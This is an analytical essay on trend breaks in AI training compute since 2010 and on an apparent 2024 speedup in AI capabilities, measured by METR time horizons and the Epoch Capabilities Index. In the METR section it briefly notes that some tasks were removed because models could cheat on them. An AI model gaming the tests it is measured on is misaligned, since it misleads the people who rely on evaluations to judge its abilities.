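Someone who followed only record-setting models would therefore see a leap in 2010, a pause, and another leap in 2012. When Sevilla and colleagues fitted lines to the records, the earlier line ended at 3 × 10^14 and the later one started at 6 × 10^16, about 200 times higher. The 2010 leap seems to depend heavily on Mikolov's model, which could have passed for an outlier late that year. Within two years several models had used more compute, so in hindsight Mikolov's model looks like an early example of the new trend.

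Together these figures suggest that compute was already above the old trend in 2010 and 2011, and that the change was obvious by 2012. The speedup may not have happened in a single year.

### No formal test

Nobody appears to have published a formal test of 2010 against 2012. In 2024, Epoch AI searched for changes of pace using only models from 2010 onward, so it had no earlier, slower period to compare with. It also required at least ten models on each side of a break. In Epoch AI's current list, the tenth model since the start of 2010 appeared in October 2011, so that rule would exclude a break in 2010.

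Later work has mostly adopted 2010 as a convention. Epoch AI currently estimates, from 428 notable models, that training compute has grown 4.7 times a year since 2010, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 5.2. It chose that starting year to focus on recent trends. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report on how governments could use computing hardware to oversee AI, also describes rapid growth "since 2010", with a doubling time of about six months. It drew its data from Epoch AI and from Sevilla and colleagues. These later uses of 2010 are not independent evidence that growth sped up that year.

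A proper test would fit the hinge regression to the whole series from the 1950s and compare it with a jump and a smooth curve.

The uncertainty interval for the break date would probably include both 2010 and 2012. Over two years, the fast trend pulls ahead of the slow one by a factor of about nine, while training compute for the five notable models from 2010 varies by a factor of about 150. With so few models around the break, and only 19 in the decades before it, a couple of unusual systems could move the estimate by a year or more. Finding more models from 2005 to 2012 would help date the break much more than adding models from the 2020s, where the slope is already well known.

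### Why 3.4 months became 5.7

The two groups also disagreed about how fast compute grew after the break, though this disagreement is easier to explain. One estimated that compute doubled every 3.4 months, the other every 5.7 months. Over five years, the first rate multiplies compute by about 200,000 and the second by about 1,500.

Sevilla and colleagues recalculated the doubling time from their own data for the period OpenAI had covered, from AlexNet to AlphaZero, and for the years after it. They did this once with all models and once without the very large ones, which they treat as a separate trend that companies started in late 2015. The table gives doubling times in months, with 95% intervals:

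| Models included | September 2012 to December 2017 | December 2017 to February 2022 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.7 (2.8 to 6.2) | 4.5 (3.3 to 7.1) | 5.7 (4.9 to 6.8) |
| Without the very large ones | 4.5 (3.2 to 7.8) | 4.2 (3.1 to 6.0) | 5.7 (5.0 to 6.8) |

Over the period OpenAI studied, 31 systems give a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to the 3.4 months OpenAI got from 15 systems. So the number of systems explains very little of the difference.

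The paper offers two readings. In one, a single trend slowed after 2017. In the other, OpenAI mixed ordinary models with a new group of much larger ones, which made growth look faster than it was for either the ordinary models or the field over the longer run. Among the seven very large models in the period, training compute doubled every 3.0 months. Sevilla and colleagues prefer the second reading, partly because they think a sharp rise in company spending explains the very large models.

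They also say that either the longer period or the separation of the large models is enough to explain the gap. Their figures support the first explanation better than the second. Extending the data to 2022 brings the doubling time to 5.7 months whether or not the large models are included. Removing the large models while keeping OpenAI's period lengthens it only from 3.7 to 4.5 months, and the interval for the 4.5-month estimate contains both 3.4 and 5.7.

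Both shorter periods in the table show faster growth than the whole period they make up. A continuous trend whose doubling time lengthened from 3.7 months to 4.5 could not average 5.7. These results are possible because the two fitted lines do not meet. With all models included, the first line ends at about 10^21 FLOP in December 2017, and the second starts at about 5 × 10^19, a twentieth of that. The first period ended just after a run of exceptionally large models, which pulled up the end of its line, and the second began with more ordinary ones. Cutting a noisy series just after a peak makes both pieces look steeper than the whole. Some of this effect remains even without the very large models, since the second line still starts at about a fifth of the level where the first ends.

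OpenAI's analysts published in May 2018 and used the data available then, so they did not choose the end date to make growth look fast. But the data ended with AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, and a very large model tilts a fitted line much more at the end of a series than in the middle.

The estimates for those models may also have been too high. OpenAI's 300,000-fold increase implies that AlphaGo Zero used about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI's current list gives 6.5 × 10^20, more than 200 times lower, without an explanation. The new figure may leave out the compute spent on simulating games. If the new figure is right, AlphaGo Zero used about 1,400 times as much compute as AlexNet, and compute doubled every 5.8 months between the two models instead of every 3.3. Two models can't replace a fitted trend, but the revision shows how much of the 2018 growth rate could depend on the estimate for a single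 system.

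## Which later changes in compute growth held up?

Researchers have proposed three changes in the growth of training compute after the speedup of 2010 to 2012: a separate class of very large models that began in late 2015, a slowdown among the largest models around 2018, and a slowdown among the largest language models around 2020. Evidence for the 2015 change mostly disappeared as the datasets grew. The two slowdowns have held up, but researchers can date each only to a window of nearly three years, and neither appears among notable models as a whole.

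### The Large-Scale Era

Sevilla and colleagues proposed the "Large-Scale Era" in 2022. In their account, it began with AlphaGo in late 2015, when companies with large budgets started to train models far above the existing trend. The paper gives the gap as 10 to 100 times in its abstract but as two or three orders of magnitude (100 to 1,000 times) in its conclusion. Compute for these models then doubled every 9.9 months (95% interval 7.7 to 17.1), while compute for all other models kept doubling about every six months.

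The researchers first picked the large-scale models by eye and then looked for a rule that would reproduce their choice. Under this rule, a model counts as large-scale if the logarithm of its compute is at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for models published within two years of it.

A rule like this finds a top group in any data. In a normal distribution, about 22% of values lie more than 0.76 standard deviations above the mean. Of the 83 models in the paper's comparison for 2016 to 2022, 20 passed the threshold, or 24%. The rule therefore selected about as many models as it would have from a single class with a wide spread.

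Sevilla and colleagues name thirteen systems that could reasonably be classed as large-scale or not, including the game-playing system OpenAI Five and the image generator DALL-E. They also tried lower thresholds. At 0.54, the number of large-scale models rose from 20 to 32, while their doubling time lengthened only from 10.3 to 11.6 months, so the growth rate hardly depends on the threshold. But if large-scale models formed a distinct class, there should be a gap below them, and lowering the threshold slightly should not add twelve models.

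The two fitted lines were also converging. The large-scale line was about 1,300 times as high as the other at the start of 2016, but only about 30 times as high by early 2022. At those rates the lines would meet in about 2027, so the two-trend description could only be temporary.

Sevilla and colleagues suggested, as an argument for a real change, that companies had become willing to spend far more on flagship projects than the earlier trend implied. They quoted rough cost estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, $12 million for AlphaStar (DeepMind's 2019 program for the video game StarCraft II) and $4.6 million for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. They noted that the two DeepMind projects had won a lot of publicity, which might have justified the expense. But these could equally have been one-off budgets, and the researchers said it was hard to tell without inside knowledge.

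In "Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning", Jaime Sevilla and his colleagues wrote that they were "not confident in the distinction" between regular-scale and large-scale models. They also thought the slower growth of the large models might be noise. If it was real, they suggested several possible explanations, including the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, the difficulty of splitting one training run across many machines, limited budgets, and large models that companies had not disclosed. Their own data gave a reason to doubt the slowdown, because compute for record-setting models from 2016 onward doubled every 7.5 months when they excluded AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, almost the same as the 7.2 months for records in the previous era.

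In its May 2024 analysis, Epoch AI replaced the 0.76 rule with one that selected models among the ten largest at release. On the new data, the old rule gave growth of 3.7 times a year between 2010 and 2024, and the new one gave 5.3 times (90% interval 4.9 to 5.7). Epoch AI also stopped fitting a separate large-scale trend. It searched the frontier as a single series for the best break and found it in 2018 rather than 2015.

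Newly added models also seem to have filled in the 2015 jump. The line that Sevilla and colleagues fitted to the records set before the end of that year ended at about 3 × 10^18 FLOP. Epoch AI's current list includes SNM-skip, a language model from December 2014, at 3.0 × 10^20, and the first AlphaGo, from October 2015, at 3.8 × 10^20. If both estimates are right, AlphaGo, the system that opened the Large-Scale Era, used only about a quarter more compute than a model from the year before. GNMT, a Google translation system, used 6.6 × 10^21 in September 2016. From SNM-skip to GNMT, the record rose 22-fold in less than two years, or about 5.5 times a year, which is close to the frontier's average pace since 2010.

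### A slowdown at the frontier around 2018

The finding that lasted from the Large-Scale Era was that its models' compute grew slowly, by about 2.3 times a year. Epoch AI later cited this as suggestive evidence that the frontier had slowed. A year earlier, Lyzhov (2021) had explicitly claimed a slowdown in *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*. He added recent large models to OpenAI's 2018 chart and argued that the trend had ended at about the time OpenAI published it. Compute for the largest training run had doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018, but less than once in the next three years. GPT-3 used only about 1.5 times as much as AlphaGo Zero. Staying on OpenAI's trend would have required a run about 100 times larger than GPT-3, which would likely have cost $200 million to $1.5 billion.

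Lyzhov was right that growth had fallen below OpenAI's trend line. No model reached the hundredfold mark until December 2023, when Google released Gemini Ultra, with an estimated 5 × 10^25 FLOP. But the size of the slowdown depends on the compute estimate for AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI's *Tracking Large-Scale AI Models* once put AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero more than ten times above any earlier model. Epoch's current list gives both much lower figures, and by those figures neither set a record, because GNMT had used at least ten times as much compute a year earlier. From GNMT to GPT-3, the record rose 47-fold in 44 months, doubling every eight months, compared with every 3.4 months on OpenAI's trend line.

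Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, wrote in January 2022 that a slowdown "may have already begun". They were mainly forecasting, based on the cost of training and the limited supply of chips.

Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, tested the idea on Epoch AI's data. He kept only models that used at least 10% as much compute as the previous record holder, and compared a straight line with a kinked one. The kinked line had a better BIC by 32 points, and he counted a difference of 5 to 10 as strong evidence. Using a related criterion, he estimated a one in fifty million chance that the straight line was better.

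The fifty-million figure is too strong because its calculation assumes the models are independent, but a model entered Lohn's sample only if it came close to the previous record. AlphaGo Zero was estimated at more than 10^23 FLOP, so later models needed more than 10^22 to qualify. That one estimate therefore affected both the height of the early trend and which later models were included. Epoch AI similarly objected that the rule is sensitive to outliers.

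Lohn also pointed out that the gaps between OpenAI's GPT models had grown from about 250 days to 500 and then 1,000, and he attributed the slowdown to diminishing returns from scale. He thought it unlikely that anyone could train a model large enough to return to the trend of the 2010s, and nobody is known to have done so. But growth did not keep slowing. Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, used about 17 times as much compute as GPT-4 had almost two years earlier, which is growth of about 4.3 times per year.

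Epoch AI's May 2024 analysis is the most thorough test so far. For several sets of models it fitted a single exponential, an exponential with a kink and one with a jump, and it recorded how far each break improved or worsened the BIC. A negative difference favors the break. The brackets hold intervals from resampling:

| Models | Type of break | BIC difference | Date of break | Growth afterwards (times a year) |
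|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten largest, without AlphaGo Master and Zero | Kink | −20.9 | January 2018 (October 2016 to August 2019) | 4.2 (3.6 to 4.9) |
| Ten largest, without AlphaGo Master and Zero | Jump | −19.2 | August 2018 (September 2014 to June 2020) | 4.8 (3.8 to 6.0) |
| Ten largest, all systems | Kink | −37.9 | January 2018 (December 2016 to January 2018) | 3.3 (2.8 to 4.1) |
| Ten largest, all systems | Jump | −44.2 | June 2018 (December 2016 to April 2019) | 4.4 (3.7 to 5.3) |
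| Ten largest language models | Kink | −14.9 | June 2020 (April 2019 to December 2021) | 5.0 (3.1 to 7.3) |
| Ten largest language models | Jump | −15.5 | June 2020 (January 2019 to February 2022) | 6.7 (3.5 to 9.3) |
| All notable models | Kink | +6.2 | December 2018 (November 2013 to October 2023) | 5.6 (3.9 to over 100,000) |
| All notable models | Jump | +9.5 | December 2018 (April 2013 to October 2023) | 4.6 (2.4 to over 100 million) |

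Epoch AI prefers the first row, a kink in January 2018 followed by growth of 4.2 times a year. It labels the interval for this date 80% in one place and 90% in another. The exponential of half a BIC difference gives rough odds between two models, so a difference of 20.9 points corresponds to about 35,000 to one. These odds are overstated too, because the ten largest models are not independent. Still, a kink beat the single exponential in every resampled dataset.

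Including the two AlphaGo systems adds 17 points to the evidence for a kink and lowers the later growth rate from 4.2x to 3.3x a year. It also makes the break's date look much more certain than it is, because with them included, resampling rarely puts the break after January 2018, just after the two systems appeared.

Epoch AI also varied the size of the frontier group from five to 20 models and found a break each time, with BIC differences between −38 and −53. For a group of ten, the difference was −39.6, close to the results with the AlphaGo systems and far from the −19.2 without them. The check therefore seems to have included those systems, so it provides little evidence about the preferred version, which excludes them.

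Predictive accuracy gives weaker support for a kink than BIC does. With the AlphaGo systems excluded, adding a kink cut Epoch AI's average squared error on held-out models only from 0.53 to 0.51, and allowing a jump raised it to 0.54. For Google DeepMind's models alone, BIC favored a kink in January 2018 by 26 points, but the prediction error rose, and Epoch AI kept the single exponential.

Much of the uncertainty about the date comes from a slow stretch in the current list of records. Between GNMT in September 2016 and ResNeXt-101, an image model from May 2018, the record rose by only a third in 19 months. If we split the series at GNMT, growth from record to record falls from about 7 times a year before to 3.6 times a year between then and Grok 4 in July 2025. If we split it at ResNeXt-101, growth is 4.8 times a year before and 4.6 after, so the slowdown almost vanishes. Records are a cruder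 guide than the ten largest models, and this doesn't overturn Epoch AI's result. But it suggests that part of the slowdown was a burst of very large models from 2014 to 2016 followed by a pause, which a kink in 2018 describes only roughly.

Epoch AI suggests that before 2018 developers had more computing power available than their experiments used. Once they saw that larger networks worked better, they could scale up quickly on small clusters of GPUs. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which made growth harder. Epoch AI says it is not confident in this explanation, which would fit a gradual change better than a sudden one.

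### The largest language models around 2020

Compute for language models has a separate history because they started far behind other models. Epoch AI's analysis of them starts from June 2017, when Google researchers published the Transformer, the network design that most later language models use. From then until May 2024, compute for notable language models grew by a factor of 9.5 a year, more than twice the factor for notable models in general. For the ten largest language models at any time, growth slowed to a factor of about 5 a year around June 2020.

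Growth in the compute used to train language models probably slowed after 2020 because they had caught up with the largest models of other kinds. GPT-1, in June 2018, used 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP, almost 500 times less than ResNeXt-101 had used a month earlier. By January 2020 Google's chatbot Meena had matched AlphaStar's 1.1 × 10^23, the highest figure until then, and in May GPT-3 used nearly three times as much as either. Until 2020 a developer could make a language model much larger by using about as much compute as others already used for game-playing or image models. After GPT-3 the largest language models used the most compute of any models, so their compute could grow only as fast as the overall maximum.

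This explanation makes the 2020 slowdown easier to believe than the 2018 one, although the BIC difference for 2020 is smaller. The 2020 kink also improved prediction more, cutting the average squared error from 0.51 to 0.42. Its date is no more certain, though, and could be anywhere from April 2019 to December 2021, a range that begins soon after GPT-2 and ends a year and a half after GPT-3.

Starting the series in June 2017 may exaggerate the change. GNMT, also a language model, came out nine months before the original Transformer and used about 900 times as much compute. Language models had therefore been at the frontier before, and the series begins just after a fall. If Epoch AI also started its ranking in June 2017, the first ten models after that date counted as the ten largest however small they were, which would make the early growth look steeper. Starting the ranking a few years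 earlier would show how much of the kink remains. Epoch AI chose June 2017 partly because it had only 21 estimates for earlier language models.

### No break among all notable models

Among all notable models since 2010, Epoch AI found no break in compute growth that fit better than a single exponential. The best fit with a kink scored 6.2 points worse on the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which means odds of about 20 to one against it, and it beat the single exponential in only 42% of resampled datasets. The kink was dated to December 2018, with an interval ten years wide, and was towards faster growth, whereas the frontier's was towards slower growth. A smooth curve with a steadily rising growth rate scored 2.7 points worse than the single exponential on BIC but had slightly lower prediction error. Epoch AI concluded that it could not rule out an acceleration.

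This result does not refute the frontier slowdown, because notable models vary much more around their trend than the largest models do. Notable models typically lie about 1.8 orders of magnitude from their trend line, a factor of about 60, while the ten largest lie about 0.7 from theirs, a factor of about five. Frontier compute grew 6.9 times a year before the release of GPT-3 and 4.2 times a year after 2018, a difference of about 0.2 orders of magnitude a year. Over the six years to 2024, that adds up to 1.3 orders of magnitude. This is more than the typical scatter at the frontier but less than the scatter among all notable models, so the test could easily have missed a similar break in the wider group.

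The two results could also both be true if the largest models pulled away from the rest during the 2010s and then grew at the same pace. That fits the growth rates, which are 4.2 times a year for the largest models after 2018 and 4.1 times a year for Epoch AI's notable models over the whole period from 2010. Lohn had allowed for something like this, writing that growth across all models might be smoother than growth among the largest. He added that testing it would take a dataset representative of all models, which a list of notable models isn't.

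### The rate that stands now

In November 2026, Epoch AI's dashboard still showed training compute for frontier language models growing by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. A separate Epoch AI analysis gives a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018 for the ten largest models of any kind, and the estimate changed little with starting years from 2017 to 2019. The analysis attributes a factor of 1.7 a year to using more chips, 1.5 to training for longer and 1.4 to faster chips. These multiply to somewhat less than 4.2 because the data on each factor come from different sets of models. For all notable models since 2010, Epoch AI's published figures range from 4.4 to 4.7 a year.

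Epoch AI now fits one exponential to each of these series and reports no newer break. The fits start in 2018 and 2020, so they assume the two slowdowns by convention, much as fits "since 2010" assume the earlier speedup. Nobody appears to have repeated the 2024 break tests with the later models or the much lower AlphaGo estimates.

Models released since May 2024 provide a rough test of the growth rates published then. Starting from GPT-3's 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, growth of 4.2 times a year predicts a largest model of about 4.8 × 10^26 by July 2025. Grok 4, released that month, used an estimated 5.0 × 10^26. Growth of 5 times a year predicts 1.2 × 10^27, and growth of 6.9 times a year, the frontier rate a forecaster would have found in June 2020, predicts about 6 × 10^27. The Grok 4 estimate is too uncertain to distinguish between 4.2 and 5, because Epoch AI's *Estimation* allows a threefold error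 either way even for its most secure figures. A forecaster who overlooked the slowdown and kept using the 2020 rate, however, would have overestimated the largest model's compute by a factor of 12 within five years.

Grok 4 was still the largest known training run in mid-2026. If the record had kept growing 5 times a year, it would have passed 2 × 10^27 by then. Lyzhov saw a similar pause in 2021 and called it a severe slowdown, but the largest runs soon began to grow again. In Epoch AI's list, GNMT had earlier held the record for 19 months and GPT-3 for more than 14. Developers now publish less about their training runs, so a run larger than Grok 4's may exist without an estimate.

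Several constraints could cause a real slowdown soon. Epoch AI found that training runs for frontier language models have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and argues that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. On current trends, runs will reach that limit around 2027 (interval 2025 to 2029). If runs then stopped getting longer and nothing else made up for it, compute growth would fall from 5 times a year to about 3.6. Developers could make up the difference with more chips, but those now take longer to arrive. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Epoch AI estimates that a laboratory can rent GPUs worth less than $30 million almost immediately, while a data center costing $10 billion to $30 billion takes two to three years to build.

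Growth in the supply of AI chips has already slowed. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's dashboard. For now, the largest training runs can grow faster than that by using a larger share of the chips or running for longer.

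## Did AI capabilities speed up in 2024?

Training compute shows no new break after 2020, but measures of what models can do began to rise faster at some point in 2024. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found the speedup in the length of the tasks that models complete, and Epoch AI found it in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The speedup looks real for programming and mathematics, but its date and shape are much less certain, and a pause in 2023 makes it look larger.

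### How the two measures work

To put model ability on a human scale, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and timed skilled people on most of them. Picking out a shell script from four file names takes a person three seconds. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour, and speeding up a trading simulation with custom GPU code takes eight. Each model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

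chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and h and β are fitted separately for each model. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A model with h of 60 minutes and β of 1 would complete 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

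The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model works, and models are usually several times faster than people at tasks they can complete. It also averages over very uneven results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5's horizon at about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

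The ECI starts from existing benchmark scores and involves no human timings. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method because most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, and few models have taken the same set of tests. They assume that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. They estimated all of these together from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Two models with no test in common can still be compared if other models took tests alongside both of them. Neither release dates nor compute enter the calculation, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

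Capability has no natural unit, so Epoch AI fixes the scale of its index by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

### METR's doubling times

Kwa and colleagues measured 13 leading models released from 2019 to early 2025 and found that the horizon doubled about every seven months, reaching about 50 minutes with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They wrote that the trend "may have accelerated in 2024", but they had little evidence for this. When they left out the very short tasks, growth from 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of the rate for the whole period.

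*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, by the AI safety researcher Greenblatt (August 2025), estimates a doubling time of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. By those figures, most of the change came in 2025.

METR (2026) revised its task suite in January. It added 73 tasks, altered 53 and removed 15, mostly because descriptions were confusing, models could cheat, or the scoring had errors. This raised the total to 228 and the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The table compares doubling times on the two suites, with METR's confidence intervals in brackets where it gave them:

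| Models released | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Doubling every 196 days multiplies a quantity by about 3.6 in a year, and doubling every 89 days multiplies it by about 17. METR did not retest the models from before 2023, so the top right figure still uses the old estimates for them.

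The new tasks lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. They raised the estimates for two newer models, GPT-5 by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, by 11%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It had also timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. The faster growth doesn't depend on the revision, because the doubling time since 2024 was already 109 days on the original tasks.

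The starting date of the fit has a larger effect. GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes on the original tasks in March 2023. The best result over the next 13 months was 8.6 minutes, and GPT-4 Turbo scored only 6.6 minutes in April 2024. A trend fitted from early 2024 therefore starts at the end of a pause in progress.

The size of the speedup depends on where we split the period. In Epoch AI's copy of METR's original estimates, the horizon grew from about nine seconds for GPT-3 in May 2020 to 289 minutes for Opus 4.5 in November 2025. If we split this period at GPT-4, the doubling time is 6.5 months before and 5.6 months after, which is a slight speedup. If we split it at GPT-4 Turbo, 13 months later, the doubling time is 8.5 months before and 3.6 months after, which is more than a twofold speedup, because the pause between the two models now falls before the split. These are slopes between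 pairs of models, much cruder than a fitted line, but a fitted line has the same problem.

Growth did not slow once the frontier returned to its old path, as it should have if the models of 2024 had only been making up for lost time. If the time horizon had doubled every seven months from the revised GPT-4 estimate of 3.5 minutes, it would have reached just under two hours by February 2026. That month METR added Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon, after a later correction, is about 12 hours.

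The 12-hour estimate is doubtful. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a statistical mistake had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. It also tested other reasonable choices. Leaving out tasks with public descriptions cut the Opus 4.6 estimate to seven hours and 11 minutes, and using different success curves cut recent horizons by up to 35%. Allowing for error in the human task times might cut them by about 30%, and METR could not rule out 60%.

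None of this brings the doubling time back to seven months. A 12-hour horizon implies a doubling every 4.6 months since GPT-4 in March 2023, a period that includes the whole pause. With a horizon of seven hours and 11 minutes, the doubling time is 5.0 months, and with a horizon 60% shorter than 12 hours, it is 5.5 months.

### Epoch AI's bent line

In December 2025, Epoch AI ran a hinge regression on the 17 models that had set records on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and dated the change in trend to April 8, 2024. Record scores rose 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, or 1.85 times as fast.

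Epoch AI compared a line with a bend to a straight line using BIC and the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalizes extra parameters less heavily. The bend lowered AIC from 48.8 to 43.6 and BIC from 50.4 to 47.0. Epoch AI converts these differences to odds of 13.5 to one for the bend on AIC and 5.7 to one on BIC. In 2,000 resampled datasets, the bend scored better about 90% of the time on AIC and 80% on BIC. This is decent evidence, but far weaker than for the 2018 kink in frontier compute, where the BIC gap was 20.9 points rather than 3.4. The odds for both bends treat the records as independent, which they aren't.

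The 90% intervals are 6 to 11 points a year for the early slope, 13 to 18 for the later one, and 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of later to early. Resampling supports a faster pace but narrows the date of the change only to a 17-month range, from March 17, 2023, to August 19, 2024.

Some of the records show why:

| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher | December 2021 | 104.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 118.6 |
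| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024 | 132.3 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.4 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 146.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 |

GPT-4 held the record for almost a year, until Claude 3 Opus beat it by less than a point. Because no model set a record in between, the data can't show when in that period the trend changed. The interval for the date of the change starts three days after GPT-4's release.

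Only six records came before the bend, and the early line fits them badly. Gopher, a DeepMind language model, lies about six points below the line, while GPT-3.5 lies six points above it and GPT-4 five. These three models account for three quarters of the squared error in the whole fit. The index rose about 17 points a year between Gopher and GPT-4, faster than after the bend, and then nearly stopped rising. The early slope of 8.3 points a year averages these two periods.

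Gopher's score could be anywhere from 82 to 110, so the steep climb may be largely measurement error. But the early slope depends on the same scores. Epoch AI found that its conclusions did not change substantially when it left out models from before 2023. That makes sense because the remaining record-setters start at GPT-4, so the early period consists entirely of the pause that followed it.

Ho and colleagues had earlier drawn a single straight line through the frontier, rising by 0.55 units a year on their original scale, or roughly 13 points a year on the ECI. That rate is between the two slopes. A forecaster using it in late 2025 would have been much closer to the recent pace than one using the slope from before 2024.

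### Why the bend comes before the first reasoning model

The usual explanation for the speedup is the arrival of reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. Developers train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, in this case often answers that a program can check. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, on September 12, 2024. That is five months after the date Epoch AI estimates for the speedup and more than three weeks after the end of the interval around that estimate, so uncertainty about the date does not quite explain the gap.

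The fitted line could place the break in April 2024 even if the change came in September, because its two segments must meet and so cannot show a jump. Suppose the index jumped by J points in September and then grew by 15.5 points a year instead of 8.3. Traced backwards, the new line would cross the old one J / (15.5 − 8.3) years before the jump. For a three-point jump, they would cross five months earlier, in April. The actual jump was about that size, since o1-mini scored four points above the previous record.

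The 17 records can't distinguish the two accounts. Separate lines for the nine records before September 2024 and the eight from then on leave a total squared error of 133, compared with 138 for the hinge in April. Both versions have four fitted parameters. The separate lines have slopes of 8.3 and 13.5 points a year, with a jump of 4.7 points between them. The September date comes from the release calendar, so this comparison tests the reasoning-model explanation directly but doesn't test whether another date would fit better.

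Still, some of the improvement came before reasoning models. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro raised the record by four points in May 2024. On METR's original tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, reached a horizon of 19 minutes in June 2024, about three times that of Claude 3 Opus from February. An updated version, also not a reasoning model, reached 30 minutes in October, ahead of o1-preview's 22.

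Developers may have started heavy reinforcement learning on checkable tasks before they released a model that reasons at length. They publish little about this training, so outsiders can't easily tell when it began. Epoch AI also cautions that "reasoning" is an imperfect label. Within a few months, developers increased the computation models use to answer, relied more on reinforcement learning, and had models write out their reasoning. The trend data can't separate the effects of these three changes.

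### A kink, a jump or a smooth curve

Epoch AI's April 2026 comparison of curves covered the ECI, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write code for unusual machine learning problems. The first three showed strong evidence of a speedup, rather than a single straight line, since 2023.

Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models predicted those three measures best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast.

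The ECI scores give a rough check on that ratio. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.1 in April 2025, the best models without long reasoning rose about 5.5 points a year, with no obvious change in 2024. From o1-mini to Gemini 3 Pro, the best reasoning models rose about 15 points a year, or 2.7 times as fast. Extending the first group to Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, raises its pace to 7.7 points a year and narrows the gap, but Qwen3-Max's score is uncertain.

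In this description, two kinds of model improved over the same period at different rates, and the frontier sped up when the faster kind took the lead. The description has no break date, so it is neither a kink nor a jump in the ordinary sense. It also depends on hindsight, because a forecaster in June 2024 could not have fitted a line to reasoning models before any had come out.

A smooth speedup is also possible, because several accelerating curves predicted well. METR still uses an exponential for the time horizon. It found that an exponential fit much better than a linear or hyperbolic trend, but that comparison ended in March 2025, when only a few reasoning models were available.

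If part of the 2024 gain was a one-off jump, forecasts that extend the slope fitted from the start of 2024 will be too high, because that slope includes the jump. If progress is instead accelerating smoothly, the same forecasts will soon be too low.

### Do the two measures share an error?

Epoch AI presented the two measures as support for each other. Both show growth becoming faster, but by different amounts and at different times. When Epoch AI applied its hinge to METR's horizons, it found a 40% speedup in October 2024. That is less than half of what it found in the ECI, and October 2024 falls outside the interval for the date of the ECI's speedup.

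The ECI and METR's time horizon are also far from independent. Ho and colleagues found that ECI-style capability scores predict the logarithm of METR's horizon well, with an R² of 0.85. The same few developers set the records on both measures. If they trained their models for the kinds of tasks in benchmarks, both measures would rise even if the models did not improve as much at everything else.

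One possible error affects only the time horizon, which METR estimates by assuming that a task gets steadily harder for a model as the time a human needs for it rises. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped that assumption when they reanalyzed results for 26 models on METR's 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They found that difficulty for models hardly rose between two and 30 minutes of human time. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains on METR's scale.

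The frontier crossed most of this easy range in 2024, from 6.6 minutes with GPT-4 Turbo in April to 30 minutes with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October. Some of that year's rapid growth, including the part before the first reasoning models, may therefore come from METR's scale. The growth of 2025 can't come from the scale, because OpenAI's o1 had already passed the easy range in December 2024, at 39 minutes. From there to Opus 4.5, the frontier doubled every 3.9 months. This problem also can't explain the ECI's speedup, because the ECI does not use human times.

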